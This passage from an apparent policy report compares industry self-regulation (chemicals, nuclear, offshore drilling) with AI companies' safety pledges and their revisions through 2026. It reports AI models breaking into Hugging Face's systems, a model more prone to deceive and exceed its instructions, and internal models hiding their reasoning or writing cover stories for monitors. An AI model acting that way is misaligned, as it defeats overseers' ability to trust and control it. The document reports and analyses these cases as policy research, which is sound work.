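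The model's assumptions favor self-governance more than real conditions do in several ways. Developers in the model can see who cheated, and they can't withdraw a promise halfway through the race, whereas Anthropic did so when it removed its pause clause. In an earlier version with more than two developers, the range in which safety needs no enforcement disappeared as the number of developers grew. The payoffs also leave out harm to anyone except the developers. Han and colleagues argue for voluntary promises partly on the grounds that punishing all unsafe work would stifle risk-taking that benefits the developers jointly, but the public might not want them to take those risks.

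### A chemical code without penalties

The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, had almost no penalties at first. Canadian producers launched it in 1985, and the main American trade association followed at the end of the decade. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

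According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no pollution level that companies had to meet. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by the time of the study.

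King and Lenox had unusually good data for testing whether this worked, because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. The number of member companies in the sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. These companies were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

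Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection, since the companies with the most to hide gain the most from appearing responsible. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about their old rate.

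Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Emissions are a poor measure of the risk of a major accident, which was the fear that Bhopal raised. The study supports the narrower finding that Responsible Care did not make its members reduce toxic emissions faster than other companies.

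This is compatible with Maxwell and colleagues' result. The threat of regulation may have pushed the whole industry to pollute less, while the code made little further difference to the companies that signed it. King and Lenox suggest that the code may even have worked as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike and so relieving the careless ones of outside pressure. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that each company has an incentive to free ride on the others' efforts, because the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself.

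Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to police themselves. Those under heavy government surveillance were more likely to follow through, while those with poor compliance records were less likely. Facilities that committed under an explicit threat of sanctions were also less likely to follow through, perhaps because they only wanted the threat to go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. For AI, their findings suggest that regular inspection would help more than a warning issued just before companies sign.

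Responsible Care is still running after almost four decades. The *Responsible Care Overview*, published by the American Chemistry Council, as the same trade association is now called, states that companies must now undergo third-party audits. But the best study of the code's early years found no benefit in its members' emissions, so a voluntary rule's survival is weak evidence that it makes anyone safer.

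### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

The nuclear industry's scheme was much stricter. In October 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended that government set strict standards and that the industry also police its own standards. Two months later, nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked in 2010. Every 24 months, about 20 inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The process took five to six weeks and ended in a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

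Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with good grades, and would probably have stopped covering a utility that left INPO. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it also notified the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close the plant.

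INPO used this power against Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job, and the company's response did not satisfy INPO. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, INPO convened a panel that condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode made INPO more powerful, because its own inspectors had found the failure before it caused an accident.

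Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of each other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, describes INPO as a powerful force for change in a nuclear industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the operators' shared reputation, since an accident at any plant could threaten them all. According to King and Lenox, Rees noted conditions that Responsible Care lacked: fewer companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC standing behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

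Critics doubted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was always ready to step in. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. In 1985, one commissioner had accused the commission's majority of hostility to the agency's mission. POGO chose these quotations to make a case, but they show that a strong industry body can also give a regulator an excuse to do less.

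By 2010 plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and a measure of collective radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its former level. Researchers find it hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belongs to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. In a presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient".

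### Offshore drilling before and after 2010

Offshore drilling also had a strong industry body, the American Petroleum Institute (API), but it had a conflict of interest because it both wrote safety standards and was the industry's main lobbyist. The Interior Department often adopted those standards as regulations. Industry representatives told the oil spill commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every operator could already meet.

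From the early 2000s the American Petroleum Institute resisted a federal proposal to make every company run a complete safety and environmental management system, preferring recommended practices that companies could follow voluntarily. Britain had required a similar approach since the aftermath of the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, and many companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico already complied with it in the North Sea. The American system stayed voluntary despite many warning signs. Operators reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and from 2004 to 2009 workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters.

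In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven workers and causing the largest spill ever in US waters. In September the Interior Department announced that the management system would be mandatory. After roughly a decade of resistance, the change took about five months, and the regulator could act that quickly because it had wanted the rule for years. The rule's content was a less abrupt change than its timing, since it gave legal force to practices that the industry already recommended.

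Other voluntary schemes ended at very different speeds. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, to fill a gap left by Congress. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, scrapped the programme in September 2008 as "fundamentally flawed". By then each of the five big investment banks had gone bankrupt, agreed to a sale or moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Environmental Protection Agency had left toxic coal ash to a voluntary plan written by the electric utilities. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash, but the agency did not complete national rules until December 2014.

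Cox could end his programme on his own, and the Interior Department was already preparing a rule. The Environmental Protection Agency, however, faced the same political opposition that had blocked regulation before the spill. This matches the earlier finding that a disaster changes policy mainly when someone has a proposal ready and access to a venue that can act.

### The cases compared

| Scheme | Trigger | Sanction | Government threat | Years of survival | Manner of ending |
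|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US | Bhopal and falling public trust | Expulsion, unused in the first decade; audits later | General fear of stricter law | About 38 so far | Still running |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | Peer pressure, insurance, referral to the regulator | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | 47 so far | Still running |
| Voluntary offshore safety systems | Resistance to a mandatory rule | None | Weak until 2010 | Roughly 10 after the federal push began | Binding rule about five months after a blowout |
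| Investment banks' own risk assessment | A gap in the law | Little | Weak: Congress had given no clear authority | 4 | Regulator scrapped it during a financial crisis |

At the time of the Bhopal and Three Mile Island accidents, the chemical and nuclear industries had no serious industry-wide safety schemes, and companies in each industry created one to rebuild trust. Before the Macondo blowout and the 2008 financial crisis, the industries involved already relied on voluntary arrangements instead of binding rules. The failure of those arrangements was part of the scandal, so promises to try harder were no longer convincing. Peach Bottom is a partial exception because the voluntary scheme itself had exposed the problem there.

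The evidence for this pattern has the same selection problem as the disaster studies. There are few cases, and the oil spill commission chose several of them to argue that self-policing should only supplement government oversight. Voluntary schemes that ended without attracting attention are missing.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that only 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, which is one reason the INPO model would be hard to transfer to oil. Only six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so their chief executives could easily meet and compare grades.

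AI developers would have less reason than utilities to help one another, though. Utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so one could lend staff to a struggling neighbour without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and may gain some when a rival has a safety failure. One company's accident would hurt the others only if the public and legislators blamed the whole industry, as they did with chemicals.

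The pace of AI development is another difficulty. INPO could inspect a plant every two years because the reactor would be much the same at the next visit. A frontier model may be obsolete in less than a year, so a two-year cycle would miss entire generations of models. An AI inspectorate would need to examine companies continuously, or at least before each major release, and would need staff who could keep up. INPO got skilled staff by matching industry salaries and borrowing employees from its members, but borrowing would be harder among AI companies, which guard their methods from one another.

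International competition weakens the sanctions. Responsible Care spread to 53 countries, but with little enforcement. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded a worldwide counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, though no international regulator can close a plant on its advice. An American inspectorate could discipline OpenAI or Google, but a Chinese developer outside it would face none of its restrictions. This matters more for AI than for nuclear power, because a Chinese model can compete with an American one almost anywhere, while a power station in China can't take customers from one in Pennsylvania.

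The Joint Commitment provides for independent audits, but no penalty has been announced for failing one, so its enforcement is closer to that of the later Responsible Care program than to INPO's. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw on the history of consumer products and energy to recommend "trust but verify", which uses industry's expertise but has outsiders check its safety claims. King and Lenox similarly suggested, from the chemical data, that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders". Google's proposed industry-backed body under federal oversight would be closer to INPO, unless it also lobbied for the industry, as the API did.

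Chemical companies kept their code for decades with hardly any penalties, so AI companies could probably keep their commitments formally in place for a long time too. A serious accident would be a harder test. After their disasters, nuclear operators and chemical producers could respond by promising common safety rules for the first time, but AI companies have already made that promise. Unless their own auditors had warned of the problem beforehand, they would be in much the same position as the oil industry in 2010.

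## What AI companies promised and what they did

If a frontier model causes a serious accident, legislators will probably ask what its developer had promised and whether the developer kept those promises. Since 2023, the central written promises have mostly become weaker, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models and let outsiders look more closely at their work.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

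The White House pledge of July 2023 contains eight commitments, two of which concern product safety. Companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. The tests had to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, as well as models acting on their own. Companies also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and governments.

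Two more commitments concern security. Companies promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other four concern public trust: marking AI-generated audio and images, reporting what each model can and can't do, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

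The seven original signatories applied their promises only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, most of them with models far less powerful than these. Many would have had nothing to do under the July wording, so the White House changed the scope for the new signatories to models more powerful than each company's own best one. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The pledge therefore had no end date, but its drafters expected law to replace it.

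The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is narrower but more demanding. Each company promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. Companies also agreed to assign responsibility internally and explain how outsiders were involved. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by choosing one it doesn't expect to reach. Only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

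### How the White House promises scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They gave the company one point for each indicator with sufficient evidence.

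Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, so this is moderate agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the promises' vague wording, and they settled disputed scores by discussion.

| Signed | Scores (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0 |
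| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3 |

(The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its published averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.)

The average across all 16 companies was 53%. One indicator is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic amounts to a single indicator.

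The first cohort scored much higher than the second, but probably not because it signed early. Inflection signed in July 2023 and still scored below the second cohort's average. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten companies outside it. Membership itself earned some companies a point for sharing information. A more important reason may be that these six were leading developers, so the promises fitted what they already did. The researchers lean towards a similar explanation.

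Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three met two of the three indicators. Reporting of flaws by outsiders had the next-lowest average, 34%, and eight companies scored zero. This is odd, because a reward for finding flaws only works if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable arrangement for sharing information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

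Every company, by contrast, reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and met the relevant indicators automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its model weights well without disclosing how. Other scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also has no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for chemical companies, so it can't show whether any company behaved differently because of the pledge.

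The scores are now almost two years old. The more recent *OpenAI Report Card* covers different promises, which OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 so that it could restructure. The graders, who are openly critical of the company, concluded that it had met the minimum requirements for control by its nonprofit foundation but not their intent. For example, the foundation had to appoint one more director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, which brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. This fulfilled the promise, but the graders think the promise required too little.

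### Exceptions for careless rivals

A company can also change its promise, as OpenAI indicated early on. In a statement for the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, it described its planned Preparedness Framework as a range of actions against catastrophe and said it would keep updating its assessments because knowledge of the risks was still developing.

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to concentrate on "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The rewrite narrowed what the company had to test. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that a mandatory test for whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had become a voluntary consideration. Researchers have found chatbots to be highly persuasive, but Fortune also noted that persuasion isn't dangerous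 in itself. Dialogue with a chatbot can mislead people, but it can also talk them out of a conspiracy theory.

The rewrite also added an exception. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

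These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge. A company that has to announce a relaxation can't lower its standards quietly, and the requirement to stay above the careless rival sets a minimum, though a low one. However, OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met. And if several developers are racing and each may drop to just above the least careful competitor, that competitor effectively sets the standard for everyone.

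The remaining rules also leave a lot of discretion. At the level OpenAI calls "High", safeguards against misuse must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that a company can lower without changing the text. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard "super vague", because outsiders can't tell how much assurance would be enough.

Google DeepMind has loosened its commitments in some ways and extended them in others. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version recommends some protections for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In September, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, five months after OpenAI stopped requiring tests for a closely related risk. It also added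 the risk that a model might resist attempts to redirect it or shut it down.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further by removing the company's best-known promise, which was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

The new policy splits the old promises into a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the entire industry. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will follow the recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

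One example of the split is the danger that an AI model could stand in for the few specialists able to design new biological weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry have a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not get dangerous help from the model or steal its weights. Anthropic guarantees only that it will take the measures it plans, not that they will meet this safety standard.

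Anthropic's reason is the collective-action problem described in earlier sections. It adds that a developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused while others carried on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts that any company could slow down without help from regulators.

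The argument is reasonable, but any developer could make it at any time, because some competitor is always moving ahead. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise in anticipation of a problem. The Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed, makes no exception for the behaviour of rivals. Anthropic has probably not broken that pledge, given how freely companies can define their thresholds, but the two texts are hard to reconcile.

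Observers disagreed about how serious this was. GovAI, whose initial reaction was rather negative, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of the protections already in place. Very strong security against theft moved from the company's own obligations to the industry recommendations, but Anthropic had not yet reached that level. The exceptions allow weaker protections, but Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections when they work better and cost about the same, which can only strengthen its own.

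The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher. It reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. The second group has a point about stability. A promise to stop when stopping becomes difficult is useful only if it lasts until then, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it required any sacrifice.

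In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to disclose information. It must publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger of its models and get outside review in some cases. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates. The goals "are not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress publicly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method for defeating the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to perform at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027.

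In its October roadmap, Anthropic also promises a policy framework on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company was working on these proposals for a shared brake on development eight months after giving up its own.

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review. In the July version, a model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. This is far more precise than "sufficiently minimize",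 but the company has already adjusted the threshold as its models approached it.

### OpenAI slows down

The clearest signs of strengthening came after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as was much of the work on a new model called Astra. The company was also adding monitoring throughout development, which required about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

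Frontier developers compete for computing power, so using a fifth more of it is a real expense, unlike a change of wording. OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader tightening, not only a reaction to the breach. The two explanations are hard to separate because Astra's abilities were alarming the company in the same weeks.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This was the first full test of an "if-then" promise at the top of the scale, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and a delay.

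But the company was rewriting the framework just as its highest threshold became relevant. Axios notes that most of the document dated from 2023, and there was a good case for updating rules written before anyone had seen such a model. It is still uncomfortable that the developer was revising the test while its own model was being assessed, and an outsider would find it difficult to tell whether an update was necessary or just convenient for the company.

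Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

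This is probably the best single piece of evidence that self-governance can work, because OpenAI found a problem through its own tests and gave up a flagship release over it. The sacrifice was limited, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objects that a private company was deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reached the public. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders might never have learned about the test results.

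### Outsiders in the building

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Risk also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't see by testing the finished model. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only while the test lasts.

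The White House pledge has the same gap. Companies promised outside testing before release, and OpenAI could have kept that promise while an unreleased model broke into another company's network. The wording has stayed the same since 2023 while the danger has moved to an earlier stage, which political scientists call drift.

Anthropic was the first to promise a remedy, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have this kind of access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to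 speed up its own model development. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI unaided.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Anthropic's original promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about its assessments with four organisations.

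| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
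| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests are any good | Six weeks on site |

These are more serious investigations than the 2023 pledge called for. The companies voluntarily let assessors examine training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models. The assessors still have much less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

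The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can still tell the public about the limits on its work, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers of the final report should therefore at least be able to see where information is missing.

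OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it plainly falls short of what Altman pledged. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the Joint Commitment, the pact with President Trump, and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. So within about nine weeks of announcing that promise, OpenAI began delivering a weaker version of it, without anyone formally withdrawing the original. This will look like an ordinary slow start if the pilots grow into something closer to employee access, and will be a small but clear case of erosion if they don't.

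### Doubts among the staff

Many of the people who carry out these policies don't think they are sufficient. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and according to these sources, many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profits first.

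The sources are anonymous and Mills did not conduct a survey, so the share of staff who hold these views is unknown. The technical complaints matter more for the stability of the commitments. Company policies rely on tests and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, but Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people watching. If so, a company might run every test it promised and still pass a model that should fail, and comparing documents would not reveal this drift.

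The companies did not deny the problem. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the week before, describes safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had already delayed early training of one recent model to improve security.

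In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. In November, six days after Mills's report, it nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay.

The abandoned clause covered training, while the new pause holds back general release, and the risks that worry Mills's sources begin before release. The old clause also bound Anthropic in advance, at least on paper, whereas the company can end the new pause whenever it likes. Still, a study of the policy's wording alone would have rated Anthropic less willing to stop in 2026 than in 2023, and its behaviour in November suggests otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary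 actions as steps towards principles that he wants legislators to adopt, so he evidently doesn't regard voluntary action as a permanent substitute for law.

### Large steps in both directions

AI companies mostly weakened the wording of their central promises. In 2025, OpenAI added an exception for careless rivals and Google added a similar condition, and in 2026 Anthropic removed its pause clause. Over the same period, the companies' conduct mostly became more cautious, though nearly all of that change came in the four months after the Hugging Face disclosure. The oldest pledges have mostly drifted, because their text stayed the same while models became dangerous at stages it hardly covers.

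Little of this was gradual. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and one revision was far more important than the others. OpenAI changed its framework substantially in a single rewrite and then began another under pressure. Epp found a similar pattern of small adjustments and occasional large ones in company budgets, but with so few revisions the resemblance is only suggestive. Slow erosion may also be under-reported, because a deleted clause is easier to notice than staff applying a vague standard a little more loosely each year, which leaves no dated document.

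The cluster of stricter measures after July 2026 could have several causes. One is imitation. Altman's pledge on evaluators came in response to Anthropic's, which shows that frontier developers can copy one another's restraint, although the usual fear is that they will copy relaxations. Another is the threat of legislation, which in Maxwell and colleagues' model grows after a scandal. The companies may also have been frightened by what their models had done and responded in proportion.

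These explanations lead to different expectations. Restraint based on fear of the models should last as long as the models keep getting more capable. Restraint meant to head off a law should weaken once a law is no longer likely, and restraint by imitation could unravel if one of the leading companies resumed at full speed. OpenAI shrank its evaluator programme between September and November, and the Joint Commitment was signed in between. That would be expected if the company was trying to head off a law, but practical difficulties with confidential information could also have caused it.

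An early test will come when the pilots end. If they began when OpenAI announced them, Transluce's six-week pilot will finish around the end of December 2026 and Apollo's four-month pilot in mid-March 2027. Nothing published so far obliges OpenAI to renew either one.

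## Public attention to AI and how its image has changed

If AI companies are holding back partly to avoid a law, their restraint depends on how long voters and legislators stay interested in AI. In punctuated-equilibrium theory, a large policy change usually requires both more attention to the issue and a worse image of the existing policy. Either can happen without the other. People may talk about AI constantly and still want companies to manage it, or they may distrust the companies for years without caring enough to act.

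### Counting attention

Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual statistical report, counts AI-related bills and regulations in the United States. It also searches legislative proceedings around the world for mentions of AI. The table presents figures from the report's 2024 and 2025 editions, with percentage changes added.

| What the Index counted | Edition | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
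|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills in Congress | 2024 | 88 in 2022 | 181 in 2023 | +106% |
| AI-related federal regulations | 2025 | 25 in 2023 | 59 in 2024 | +136% |
| Mentions in legislatures worldwide | 2024 | 1,247 in 2022 | 2,175 in 2023 | +74% |
| Mentions in legislatures worldwide | 2025 | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 | +21% |

Attention clearly grew, but it is hard to tell how fast. Members of Congress usually introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year Congress, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of the second. A new Congress began in 2023, so the calendar probably explains part of the doubling. The two editions also give different figures for worldwide mentions in 2023. Comparing the older edition's figure for 2023 with the newer edition's figure for 2024 would show a 13% fall, although mentions rose that year.

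Hearings on AI are hard to count because the Policy Agendas Project has no topic for AI. A hearing on automated hiring could fall under labour, and one on chip exports under trade. Researchers who want to track AI hearings over time have to search for keywords, and their totals will depend on the words they choose.

Even a perfect series from 2022 to 2026 would contain only four yearly changes. The kurtosis of four numbers can't exceed 2.33, which is below the normal distribution's 3. The series would therefore measure as less punctuated than a normal distribution even if AI hearings had stayed level until 2025 and risen a hundredfold in 2026.

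The *AI Index* usually comes out in spring and covers the previous year, so its count for 2026 isn't due until 2027. Most of the evidence for a recent surge therefore comes from journalists. On 12 September, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that this was the week the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness". He attributed this largely to an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly, warning of possible doom. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in the campaign that followed. After the vote, Hendrix (2026) concluded in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that technology policy was "no longer a side issue".

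### A public that was already worried

For decades, press coverage of AI was mostly favorable. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues, found that articles in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 also discussed benefits more often than risks.

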